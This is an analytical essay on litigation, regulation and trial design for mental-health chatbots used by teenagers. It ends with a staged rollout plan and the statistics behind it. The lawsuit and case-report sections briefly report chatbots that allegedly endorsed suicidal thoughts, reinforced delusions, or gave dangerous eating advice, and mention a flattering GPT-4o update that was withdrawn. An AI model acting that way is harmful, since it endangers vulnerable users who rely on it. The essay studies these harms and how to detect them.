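Moen's (2026) *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a survey of court records published by an app maker, reports that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026. Several families have sued over the deaths of teenagers, and most of what is publicly known about those deaths comes from the families' allegations.

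| Who sued | What they allege | What courts have decided | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megan Garcia, against Character.AI's maker, its founders and Google | The app caused the death of her 14-year-old son | Most claims could proceed, with no finding on whether they were true | Settled, and dismissed in October 2026 |
| Families in three other suits, against Character.AI's maker and others | The app harmed their children | No finding of liability | Settled, and dismissed in October 2026 |
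| Families and individual users, against OpenAI in California | ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts | The cases should be handled together | 33 cases pending on 1 December 2026 |
| Florida and eight other states, against OpenAI | OpenAI misled the public, including parents, about safety | Nothing by 25 October 2026 | Pending |

In May 2025 the judge declined to dismiss most of Garcia's case over Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, which the US constitution might have protected. She also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in it, such as an alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The settlement ended the case before a trial could test the allegations. A company may settle a weak claim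 to save money or a strong one to avoid a verdict, so a settlement is little evidence either way.

The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had struggled to earn revenue and faced lawsuits, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Like AllHere's collapse in Los Angeles, the bankruptcy shows that a supplier can fail while children are still using its product.

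The California cases against OpenAI began with 12 that a court agreed to coordinate in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle similar cases together and doesn't indicate whether they have merit. The count of 33 comes from Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). That family's son was 15, and his father alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led to his death. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the father says that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of the boy's sessions. Logs like these can establish what ChatGPT wrote to him but not what he would have done without it.

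The states mostly rely on different law. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October, accusing OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. A state could win by showing that the company had no good basis for its claims, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. These suits therefore bear more directly on how much evidence a company should have before it offers a product to children.

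### New limits for minors

Companies changed their products while these cases were going on. News Sniffer's *‘Sliding into an abyss’*, an archived news story, reports that OpenAI announced changes to how ChatGPT responds to distressed users after a teenager's family sued in August 2025. The next month OpenAI introduced parental controls, which let a parent link to a teenager's account, set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and get an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters by late November.

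The timing suggests that the companies were responding more to lawsuits and public pressure than to new research. The limits may still be wise, but their effects are uncertain. A 15-year-old can give a false age or move to another chatbot. An alert may save one pupil but reveal another's distress to the parents who are causing it.

Withdrawing a chatbot can also hurt its users. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with 58 users of Soulmate, a companion chatbot that shut down. Users compared the loss to the death of a loved one, and some tried to recreate their companion with other chatbots.

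Researchers could study the effect of Character.AI's age limit by comparing changes in distress among 17-year-old users, who were due to lose open-ended chat, with changes among 18-year-olds, who kept it. Because the two groups are nearly the same age, a sudden difference between them would be some evidence of the limit's effect, provided that enough 17-year-olds actually stopped using it.

### Judging a single case

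A case report is a clinician's account of what happened to one patient. It can prove that the patient came to harm while using a chatbot and, with a log, what the chatbot wrote, but it usually can't prove that the chatbot caused the harm. Maxwell's screenshots were enough to show that Tessa could give dangerous advice, especially once Conason had received similar advice. But both women were testing Tessa, so their screenshots can't show whether the advice made anyone ill.

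Doctors often use a ten-question checklist that Claudio Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981 to judge whether a drug caused an adverse reaction. The drug's role is rated doubtful for a total score of 0 or less, possible for 1 to 4, probable for 5 to 8 and definite for 9 or more.

Nobody designed the checklist for chatbots, but it shows how the reasoning works. Suppose a 17-year-old develops delusions after weeks of heavy chatbot use. She gets:

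- 2 points because the delusions began after the chatbot use did;
- 1 point because they eased when she stopped;
- 1 point because they were worst in the weeks when she used it most;
- 1 point because a psychiatrist confirmed them;
- minus 1 because she was also sleeping three hours a night, which could have caused them.

Her total is 4, so the chatbot's role is "possible". If her doctors could rule out every other cause, the score for that last answer would change from -1 to 2, and the total of 7 would make the chatbot's role "probable". If the delusions also returned when she went back to the chatbot, the total would rise to 9, which is "definite". No ethical doctor would try this on purpose, though a patient may do it herself. Even then, the renewed use might be an early symptom of a relapse already under way.

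Suicide is much harder to judge in this way, because nobody can observe whether the person improves after they stop using the chatbot, and there are nearly always other possible causes. A case would seldom score above "possible", even if the death would not have happened without the chatbot. A low score therefore doesn't show that the chatbot played no part.

A case report can also give strong evidence of what made a patient ill but weak evidence of a chatbot's role. In 2025 doctors at the University of Washington described a 60-year-old man who became paranoid after replacing his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. Blood tests showed bromide poisoning, and he recovered with treatment, so the doctors could be confident about what had made him ill. He said he had made the switch after consulting ChatGPT, but the doctors never saw the conversation.

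A few cases can be convincing when the harm is unusual. Doctors linked thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, to severe limb defects partly because such defects were otherwise extremely rare. Depression, self-harm and delusions were common long before chatbots, so a few cases among users are much weaker evidence that a chatbot caused the harm.

### Twenty-two harms and no rates

Suppose four million American teenagers ask chatbots for emotional support and 6 in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year. About 240 of these users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised the risk by a tenth, there would be 24 more deaths a year, and nobody could identify those 24 from the individual files. Detecting such an increase would require comparing large groups.

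Counting news stories doesn't help much, because journalists choose the most striking cases and often cover the same ones. ICT&Health's *Generative AI and mental health* (2026) describes an analysis of 71 articles that covered only 36 cases.

The review by Diel and colleagues is the broadest survey of research on these harms so far. It covers 119 articles and lists 22 types of harm, from invented advice and emotional dependence to the sudden shutdown of a service. The list comes from 32 articles of theory and commentary, so it isn't a classification of things that have happened to users. The reviewers concluded that it remains unclear how often the harms occur and how badly they affect people. Thirteen of the 32 articles raised privacy and only one raised sudden shutdown, but these counts measure how common each concern is among scholars rather than how often users experience each harm.

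Of the review's 29 articles with data on people using chatbots for mental health support, or on tests of that use, 18 examined replies to invented or standard messages and only one was a case report. The reviewers looked for harm and deliberately left out studies of benefit, so their list can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

One study in the review assessed 3,843 adolescents at two points in time. Anxiety and depression at the start predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence at the start did not predict later anxiety or depression. This suggests that, on average, distress leads to dependence more than the reverse, though dependence may still have badly harmed a few of the adolescents.

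A district can act on a single case without knowing how often the harm occurs. If the chatbot gives one pupil dangerous advice, the district should stop it from doing so again, whether or not she followed the advice. To make the case useful as evidence, staff should save the conversation and record when any symptoms began, how much she was using the chatbot, what else was happening in her life, and whether she improved after she stopped using it. They also need to know how many pupils were using the chatbot at the time, because without that number they can't calculate a rate, even from a complete set of cases.

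## Schemes that allow limited use while evidence is gathered

Some public bodies let a product reach a limited group of people before its maker has proved that it works, provided the maker collects evidence in the meantime. The US FDA runs a pilot for digital devices called TEMPO. Germany lists health apps provisionally and requires insurers to pay for them. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service on treatments, publishes "early value assessments". Utah makes agreements with individual AI companies, including ElizaChat, which has a chatbot for teenagers.

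| | TEMPO | German provisional listing | NICE early value assessment | Utah and ElizaChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed to enter | Data on safety and a reasonable expectation of benefit | Approval as a low-risk medical device, early data from use and a study plan | Enough early evidence to make a benefit plausible | A plan to monitor and limit risks |
| Who can use the product | Patients in one Medicare payment model, under a clinician | Patients with the listed diagnosis | Health service patients, often with a professional's support | Teenagers in Utah |
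| Data the maker owes | Results from real use, and adverse events | A comparative study that shows a benefit | Evidence to fill the gaps that NICE names | Reports to the state's AI office |
| Deadline | Agreed with each maker | 12 months, or up to 24 with an extension | Set in each evidence plan | 12 months, renewable once |
| If it fails | The FDA can enforce the normal rules again | The product comes off the list | NICE can revise or withdraw its recommendation | The state can impose penalties if the company doesn't fix a violation |

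### TEMPO and Medicare patients

Medicare is the US federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. In July 2026 it started ACCESS, a payment model that rewards providers when patients with certain chronic conditions, including depression and anxiety, get better. Software could help those providers, but ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* describes a "chicken-and-egg" problem for its makers. They struggle to get FDA authorisation without data from real use, and they can't easily collect that data before anyone will use the product.

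The FDA announced TEMPO in December 2025 to get around this. It lets selected makers supply digital health devices to ACCESS providers without premarket authorisation. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* lists what a maker should be ready to submit, including data on safety and likely benefit, performance goals, a statistical plan, a timetable for applying for authorisation, and interim reports on adverse events and new risks, perhaps every six months. The device must not have the potential for serious risk to patients, and it must be intended for use alongside clinician-supervised treatment. The maker can't offer it for the same purpose outside ACCESS unless the FDA has authorised it.

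In July 2026 the FDA chose Dexcom, which makes glucose monitors, as the pilot's first participant. By 21 August it had added Cadence, Limbic and SonderMind, and two of the four products, Cadence's and Limbic's, use generative AI, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*. The agency plans to admit up to ten makers in each of four areas of medicine, one of which is depression and anxiety.

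Limbic's product, Unpacked, is the closest to a support chatbot. Its voice agent phones patients, including on landlines, for 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. Clinicians review the content of the sessions, get real-time safety alerts and can take over, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. SonderMind's app is for adults aged 22 and over to use alongside therapy or medication. MedTech Dive reports that it is not for people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder.

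Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, told Fierce Healthcare that the company had submitted more than 100 pages to the FDA, including nine peer-reviewed studies, which is far more than most schools see. But the FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* states that the agency has not evaluated whether the selected devices work for the uses in the pilot. In the randomised trial of Limbic's earlier text-based app, anxiety and depression fell no more than with a digital workbook. Harper also cited a company study in which patients formed a better working relationship with a voice agent than with a text one, but this doesn't show that the voice agent relieves depression.

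Critics object that companies are largely defining their own safety boundaries, according to Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), which appears to summarise a report in the health news outlet STAT. The criticism is partly justified, because the maker proposes its own performance goals and describes who should use the device, although the FDA decides whether to accept these proposals. The FDA's list also doesn't require a comparison group, so the data may not show how many patients would have improved without the device. ACCESS providers could find out by randomly choosing which patients start using the device immediately and which start a few months later.

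Payment rates also affect how closely clinicians supervise. Harper said that ACCESS pays fairly low rates, set almost as if providers were expected to use technology to cut costs. A clinician with 30 hours a week could conduct 90 sessions of 20 minutes. If she spent five minutes reviewing each of the voice agent's sessions, she could cover 360, and if she opened only those that triggered an alert, she could cover thousands. All three could be called clinical oversight, but the last depends almost entirely on the alert system.

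The FDA may agree not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics committees for devices in the TEMPO pilot. This is hard to justify when the purpose is to learn whether unproven devices help patients. ACCESS still gives patients some protection, because it requires providers who use a TEMPO device to obtain enhanced consent, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*. A teenager who gets a chatbot from their school might be covered by neither the FDA's rules nor the ACCESS consent requirement.

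### Germany's trial year

Germany has run such a scheme the longest. Since 2020, doctors there have been able to prescribe apps from an official directory, and the public insurers that cover about nine in ten residents must pay for them. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices lists an app permanently if its maker already has good evidence of benefit. If the maker has only promising early data, the institute can list the app provisionally while the maker runs a study.

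The maker then has 12 months to show a "positive healthcare effect". This can be a medical benefit, such as fewer symptoms, or an improvement in how patients manage their illness or get care. The study has to compare patients who use the app with patients who don't. The institute can extend the period by up to 12 months, and many makers have needed the extra time. An app that fails comes off the list. Its maker must wait at least a year before applying again with new evidence, and can't have a second provisional listing.

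During the first year, the maker sets its own price, within limits. Initial prices have averaged around €500 to €600, usually for a 90-day course, while the prices insurers later negotiated averaged a little over €200. If 5,000 patients use an app in its first year at €500 each, insurers pay €2.5 million and don't get it back if the app turns out to be useless.

This money lets a small company pay for a trial that it could not otherwise afford. But the system can also hurt companies whose apps pass. If the two sides agree on a price after the thirteenth month, it still applies from that month, so the maker may have to repay the difference. In 2023 aidhere, whose obesity app had been permanently listed, filed for insolvency after an arbitration board cut the app's price by more than half. A 2024 law requires at least a fifth of the negotiated price to depend on measures of success.

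### Whether provisional products are ever withdrawn

The main objection to these schemes is that provisional use soon becomes permanent. Patients get used to the product, the maker's staff depend on the income from it, and an official who withdraws it has to defend the decision.

The German record only partly supports this. According to the national association of public insurers, the directory had admitted 68 apps by the end of 2024. Only 12 had shown a benefit when they were admitted, and the other 56 entered provisionally. By the end of 2024, roughly half of the 56 had become permanent, about nine apps had left the list, and the rest were still in their trial period.

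In Germany, about a quarter of the provisional apps that had reached a result left the list. The overall figure is lower, at nine out of 68 (13 per cent), because it includes apps still in their trial period and apps admitted permanently because they had already passed. Removal is a real possibility, probably because the law ends a provisional listing unless the maker produces the evidence, so nobody has to prove that the app is bad.

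A more serious problem is that the test may be too easy. If every maker had run a trial that passes 80 per cent of apps that work and 2.5 per cent of those that don't, more than 90 per cent of the apps would have to work for three quarters to pass. The share could be high, because the institute turns away weak applicants and others withdraw before listing. But many of the trials compared the app with a waitlist or ordinary care and relied on patients' ratings of their own symptoms, so some of the permanently listed apps might not have beaten a good sham app.

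The record is also a poor guide to chatbots that write their own replies. Most of the German apps were structured courses, and a chatbot's model could change twice during a 12-month trial period.

A school district can copy the German default by signing a contract that ends on a fixed date unless an agreed study shows a benefit. This puts the burden of proof on the chatbot's supporters, whereas automatic renewal would put it on the critics.

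### NICE and children's therapy

In 2023, NICE used its scheme to recommend several digital courses of cognitive behavioural therapy for young people aged 5 to 18 with mild to moderate anxiety or low mood, while the courses' makers gathered more evidence. The courses are guided self-help, meaning a mental health professional supports each child who uses them.

In an early value assessment, NICE considers whether a product meets an important need and whether the evidence so far makes a benefit plausible. It then identifies the gaps in that evidence and publishes a plan for filling them. Makers must confirm within six months that arrangements for collecting the data are in place, and report every year after that. If they don't, NICE can revise or withdraw its recommendation. It can also limit a product to use in research from the start.

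The recommendation comes with no funding, so local health services decide whether to buy the product. England's health service therefore risks less money on a failed product than German insurers do, but a small maker may be unable to pay for the study it has promised. The plan also depends on clinics recording the right information about children who may stop attending.

The courses NICE recommended included support from a professional as part of the treatment and were not open-ended chatbots, so a school district couldn't cite them as evidence for a chatbot that pupils use alone at night. The district could still follow NICE's practice of publishing the gaps in its evidence, so that parents know what hasn't been tested.

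### Utah's agreement with ElizaChat

Utah's scheme comes closest to the district's plan. A 2024 state law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and allowed it to relax some rules for companies that want to test AI products. One of the first agreements was with ElizaChat, which planned to offer its wellbeing chatbot for teenagers through schools.

The company worried that a chatbot's advice might count as practising therapy without a licence. Under the agreement, if the chatbot breaks the rules, the company gets 30 days to correct the problem before the state penalises it. In return, the company has to share information with the office and explain how it will keep users safe. The state can also limit how many people use a product or where they use it.

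Thirty days to fix a fault is reasonable if a chatbot gives clumsy homework advice but far too long if it encourages pupils to starve themselves, so any school that used it would need the power to switch it off the same day. The agreement is mainly a way for the company to avoid penalties and for the state to learn how to regulate such products. It doesn't require a controlled trial, so a company could complete its 12 months without a violation and still not know whether the chatbot had helped anyone. What Utah learned about these products informed a 2025 law that requires mental health chatbots to tell users they are not human and restricts the sale of users' data.

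### Trading evidence before sale for monitoring afterwards

Germany allows the controlled study to come later but still requires it. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA went further, asking whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative AI device if its maker monitors it closely once it is on the market. Monitoring would then replace some of the premarket evidence.

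The agency received more than 500 comments on the paper, and their advice differed widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Innolitics, the consultancy that strongly supports the trade, argues that any serious manufacturer would monitor its product anyway. It told other companies that if they answered only one of the FDA's 26 questions, it should be this one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted the rules to scale with risk and take account of safeguards, performance data and controls after sale. Dr David Ruttenberg, an autism advocate, objected that the paper doesn't mention neurodivergent users (Ruttenberg (2026), in *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices*).

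His objection matters for monitoring because the FDA suggests, among other things, that clinicians review a sample of conversations. If 2 per cent of users are autistic, a random sample of 1,000 conversations will include about 20 of theirs. If the chatbot badly misunderstands autistic users in 5 per cent of their conversations, there is about a 36 per cent chance that the reviewers won't see a single case. The reviewers would need to sample more heavily from such groups, which requires knowing who belongs to them.

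Answers to an earlier FDA request, from late 2025, suggest that it could be difficult to secure monitoring after sale in exchange for earlier entry. The FDA had asked how to monitor AI devices in real use. Patients wanted stronger reporting after sale and medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, while device companies wanted the agency to rely on its existing rules, MedTech Dive reported. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* also reports that industry groups called current controls sufficient. A company can reasonably oppose a universal requirement and still accept monitoring as a condition for its own product. But if companies could sell earlier under the existing controls, patients would have less evidence before sale and little more afterwards.

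Public Citizen asked in 2024 for requirements that monitoring be robust and that makers notify users, but not in exchange for weaker trials. The FDA has also asked how manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others should divide the work of monitoring, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). If none of them is clearly responsible, each may assume that another is reading the conversations.

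Lenz thinks the proposed controls after sale may require new legal powers. The FDA would be unwise to accept weaker initial evidence before it has the power to enforce the monitoring. TEMPO could still change what the agency expects without any formal decision. Covington points out that the FDA authorised the first change control plans for AI devices in 2020, years before Congress and the agency set out formal rules for them. The terms the FDA agrees with Limbic could influence later products in the same way. The agency also plans draft guidance on the evidence it recommends for generative AI "conversational devices" for mental disorders, according to FDA Law Blog.

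## How many users each stage needs, and for how long

A school district that releases a chatbot in stages has to decide how many pupils may use it at each stage, and for how long. Both depend mainly on how rare a harm the district wants to rule out, and on whether that harm also happens to pupils who don't use the chatbot.

### When nobody has come to harm

Some harms can come only from the chatbot, such as a reply that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. Suppose each user has a probability *p* of getting such a reply. The chance that one user avoids it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* users avoid it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If nobody has had such a reply, the district can ask how high *p* would have to be for that clean record to have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

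(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three. If none of *n* users has come to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/*n*, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit.

| Users with no serious harm | The true rate could still be | Pupils harmed at that rate, out of 50,000 |
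|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 5,000 |
| 106 (as many as received Therabot in its trial) | 2.8 per cent | 1,400 |
| 500 | 1 in 170 | 300 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 |

These are upper limits, so the true rate may be far lower or even zero. But the rule assumes that staff would notice every harm. If they would notice only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

The same rule applies to conversations. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) describes a pilot with 299 adults in which clinicians reviewed the chatbot's automated safety checks. Suppose reviewers in a pilot like this read 1,200 sessions and found no missed crises. Up to 0.25 per cent of sessions could still contain one. If 50,000 pupils each had one conversation a week, that would mean up to 125 missed crises weekly. The real limit would probably be a little higher, because sessions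 with the same person tend to be alike.

More users can't make up for a short trial. A trial with 1,200 pupils for one month and a trial with 100 pupils for a year both provide 1,200 pupil-months of use, but only the second could reveal a dependence that takes six months to develop.

### When the harm also happens without the chatbot

Some pupils would suffer harms such as self-harm or a mental health emergency even without the chatbot, so the district needs a comparison group as well as a count. That requires many more pupils.

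Assume that 3 per cent of pupils suffer a given serious event in a term, and that the chatbot raises this to 3.6 per cent. Across 50,000 pupils, that would be 300 extra events a term. The district wants 80 per cent power, meaning that if the rise is real, eight in ten such trials would detect it. It can work out the number of pupils in four steps:

1. Measure the noise. With *n* pupils in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √[(0.03 × 0.97 + 0.036 × 0.964)/*n*], or about √(0.0638/*n*).
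2. Decide what counts as detection. At the usual 5 per cent level, the observed difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors.
3. Allow for bad luck. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all trials would fall short of that mark. For eight in ten to reach it, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total.
4. Solve for *n*. Setting 0.006 equal to 2.80 × √(0.0638/*n*) gives *n* = 2.80² × 0.0638/0.006², or about 13,900 pupils in each group.

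The district would probably assign whole schools to each group, since pupils in the same class would share the chatbot. With 100 pupils per school and an intraclass correlation of 0.01, meaning that 1 per cent of the variation lies between schools, it has to multiply the number of pupils by 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99. Each group then needs about 27,700 pupils in 277 schools, or 55,400 pupils in total, which is more than the district's 50,000. A slightly weaker trial with all 50,000 would still give the chatbot to 25,000 pupils before the district knew whether it was safe.

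Larger effects are much easier to detect. If the chatbot doubled the rate from 3 to 6 per cent, about 750 pupils per group would be enough, or 1,500 if the district assigned whole schools. A moderately sized trial can therefore rule out a large increase in a common harm, but not a small one.

Districts could detect smaller risks by combining their results. If eight districts each gave the same chatbot to 4,000 pupils and kept 4,000 others as a comparison group, they would have 32,000 pupils in each group. That is enough to detect the rise to 3.6 per cent and to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 for a harm that only the chatbot could cause.

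### Earlier signs of harm

When the district can't reach such numbers, it can measure things that happen more often and probably come before serious harm. Surgery has a similar problem. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of software that labels anatomy during gallbladder operations, notes that major bile duct injury is so rare that studying it requires trials at many hospitals and long-term monitoring. The review recommends choosing intermediate outcomes in advance, but warns against assuming that better technical performance means fewer injuries.

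For a support chatbot, useful early signs include:

- **Average distress.** A questionnaire score carries more information per pupil than a yes-or-no event. About 390 pupils per group are enough to detect a worsening of 0.2 standard deviations, or 780 if the district assigns whole schools.
- **Pupils who get clearly worse.** An average can hide them, so the district should count everyone whose score worsens by an amount fixed in advance. Detecting a rise from 10 to 13 per cent takes about 1,800 pupils per group, or 3,500 with whole schools.
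- **Contact with counsellors.** If distressed pupils stop seeing the counsellor after they get the chatbot, it may be replacing better help.
- **Missed disclosures.** Staff can read conversations and count how often a pupil mentioned danger and the chatbot failed to respond properly.

The last sign is the most direct, but small trials produce few examples of it. If 1 pupil in 20 discloses something serious during a term, a term-long trial that gives 500 pupils the chatbot will produce about 25 disclosures. Even if the chatbot handles all 25 well, it could still mishandle up to about 11 per cent of disclosures in wider use. The rest of the evidence has to come from simulated conversations.

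Use and satisfaction are poor substitutes. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew had looked good on both.

### Stopping rules

If no stopping rule is set in advance, the people who chose the chatbot will have to decide what bad results mean, and they will usually be able to find a reason to continue.

Each look at the data gives a useless product another chance to pass, so a trial with repeated checks needs stricter thresholds for success. The statistician Stuart Pocock proposed using the same threshold at every check, about 1.6 per cent if there are five. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's method makes early success almost impossible and leaves the final threshold at about 4 per cent. Their method suits the district better, because the district rarely has a good reason to end a trial early just to expand sooner.

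For harm, a simple count may work better. Suppose that 500 pupils use the chatbot, and that the district would tolerate dangerous replies to 1 pupil in 1,000 but not to 1 in 100. It could stop at the second pupil or the third:

| Rule | Chance of stopping if the rate is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of stopping if the rate is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the second pupil | 9 per cent | 96 per cent |
| Stop at the third pupil | 1.4 per cent | 88 per cent |

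Stopping at the second makes more sense, because a needless pause does less harm than a dangerous chatbot. Staff can check the count every day without making these percentages worse, since the count never goes down. The tolerable rates depend on the balance of benefit and harm in the threshold formula.

Staff should still switch the chatbot off after the first dangerous reply, until they understand what went wrong. The rule should specify who outside the project can enforce it and who will contact pupils who were relying on the chatbot. Missing data should count against expansion too. If a third of pupils don't complete the final questionnaire, the district can't assume that those pupils are well.

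### Published proposals for stages

The best-known proposal for therapy chatbots organises the stages by how much the software does alone. Stade, Stirman and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare*, compare these stages to the development of self-driving cars and use treatment for insomnia as an example:

1. **Assistive.** The model collects a patient's sleep diary before a session, and the therapist does the rest.
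2. **Collaborative.** The model drafts a summary of the diary and a new sleep schedule, and the therapist corrects them before the patient sees them. A chatbot could also talk to the patient while a clinician watches and takes over when necessary.
3. **Fully autonomous.** The model delivers the whole course of treatment without direct oversight.

They would first measure suicidality, self-harm and risk to others, and require evidence that a product causes no harm, or very little harm outweighed by its benefits. They would then compare it directly with standard treatment. They also want errors graded by seriousness, so that missing a mention of suicide is unacceptable while getting a partner's name wrong is tolerable. They doubt that full autonomy will be appropriate in the short or medium term, and leave open whether it ever will be.

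Moving from the second stage to the third is the hardest step to justify. A trial of the second stage tests the chatbot and the therapist together, but it can provide evidence about the chatbot alone if the therapist records every correction. If she changes 2 per cent of drafts because they are unsafe, patients would have received those drafts in the third stage. But Stade and colleagues warn that busy therapists may not check properly, especially if employers give them more patients because of the AI help. A low correction rate is therefore reassuring only if somebody has also tested the therapist, for example by slipping in a few deliberately bad drafts.

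Other proposals borrow the phases of drug trials. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, made an early attempt. Anbil and Khot (2026), in *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials*, describe a more recent framework by Jacqueline You and colleagues, which also covers software that is not a medical device:

| Phase | What happens | What the team should establish before moving on |
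|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety | The model runs on old records, or silently | It works for the intended population and is not biased against part of it |
| 2. Efficacy | It runs on live data, with little or no effect on care | It performs well in controlled conditions, and staff know who will act on its output |
| 3. Effectiveness | Staff use it in several settings | It improves outcomes compared with current care |
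| 4. Monitoring | It is in general use | Its performance lasts, or the team updates or withdraws it |

Like shadow deployment, the first two phases can't show where a whole conversation with a chatbot would lead. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is probably Stade's collaborative stage, in which a person approves each reply.

In *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health*, Arnaout, Goel and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of maturity, with deeper evaluation as a tool's role and potential harm increase. Technical tests come first, then studies with experts and users, and finally evidence on long-term effects, safety and fairness in real settings. Of 60 research papers they sampled, 68 per cent were at the first level, 32 per cent at the second and none at the third.

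One of their case studies shows that a larger stage can reveal problems affecting a minority of users. Sharma and colleagues worked with mental health professionals to build a tool that helps people rewrite negative thoughts. They ran a randomised study with 2,067 people on the website of the charity Mental Health America, then tested the tool with 15,531. Most users reported feeling better, but the tool worked less well for those aged 13 to 17. The researchers made its suggestions simpler and more casual, and in a follow-up trial this helped teenagers without making the tool worse for others. A pilot with 100 people would probably have included too few teenagers to reveal the problem. However, the results rely on users' own ratings, and the tool does one narrow task instead of holding open-ended conversations.

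These proposals help more with ordering the stages than with choosing how many users each one needs. The FDA has not settled the question of numbers either. According to Innolitics, the agency asks in its 2026 discussion paper how makers should set sample sizes for clinical confirmation.

### A staged plan for the district

The plan below assumes the chatbot has already passed several thousand simulated conversations and an ethics committee has approved the trials. The numbers are suggestions that follow from the calculations above.

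| Stage | Users and time | Supervision | Comparison group | Evidence needed to continue | Result that stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 pupils aged 16 and 17, half of them disabled, for four weeks at school | A counsellor in the room, who reads every conversation that day | None | Pupils can explain the advice, and every test alert reaches a counsellor within five minutes | One dangerous reply or missed disclosure |
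| 2 | 500 anxious pupils aged 13 to 17, for a term, at home as well | A counsellor on call whenever the chatbot is on, and staff who read every conversation by the next day | 500 similar pupils with a workbook, chosen by lottery | Anxiety falls more than with the workbook | Dangerous replies to two pupils, or clearly more distress than with the workbook |
| 3 | 4,000 pupils of all kinds in 40 schools, for a school year | A counsellor on call, and staff who read flagged conversations and a random tenth of the rest | 4,000 pupils in 40 schools that wait, chosen by lottery | No more pupils get clearly worse than in the waiting schools, and distressed pupils still see counsellors | More serious events or clear worsening than in the waiting schools, beyond a limit set in advance |
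| 4 | All 50,000, with schools joining in random order over a year | As in stage 3, but with a random hundredth of conversations | Schools that have not joined yet | An independent review before each yearly renewal | Any earlier stopping result, or alerts that staff can't answer in time |

Stage 1 tests whether the practical arrangements work, and is far too small to show that the chatbot is safe. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, describes an eye-screening system that matched specialists in a large study of past data but failed in Thai clinics because of poor lighting and slow internet. Thirty pupils could be enough to reveal a similar problem, such as a chatbot that times out while a pupil with a head pointer is still typing.

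Stage 2 enrols anxious pupils because adults with symptoms benefited most in trials. It also adds pupils at risk of self-harm, whom stage 1 excludes, because staff are still reading everything at this stage. It could detect an advantage for the chatbot over the workbook as small as about 0.18 standard deviations. The chatbot may well fail to beat the workbook, as Limbic's did with adults, and the district could then buy workbooks instead.

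Stage 3 would probably detect a rise in serious events from 3 to 4.7 per cent in a term, but it would have only about a one in five chance of detecting the rise to 3.6 per cent. A chatbot could therefore pass stage 3 even if it caused the smaller rise, and the district should explain this risk to parents before stage 4. The random order in stage 4, known as a stepped-wedge design, lets the district keep comparing schools while the chatbot reaches everyone. Patricia Arean, a psychologist who spoke to the FDA's advisers in 2025, mentioned this design as an alternative to an ordinary trial.

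Supervision limits the pace as much as statistics do. If each pupil has one conversation a week and staff need three minutes to read it, stage 2 takes 25 hours of reading a week. Reading everything in stage 4 would take 2,500 hours, so staff would read one conversation in a hundred, which would again take about 25 hours, plus the time for flagged conversations. At the same meeting, according to the FDA summary, a committee member asked how to stop companies from meeting a "human in the loop" requirement with too few staff. Chase Chick, whose company uses licensed counsellors in that role, said regulations should require enough counsellors for the number of users.

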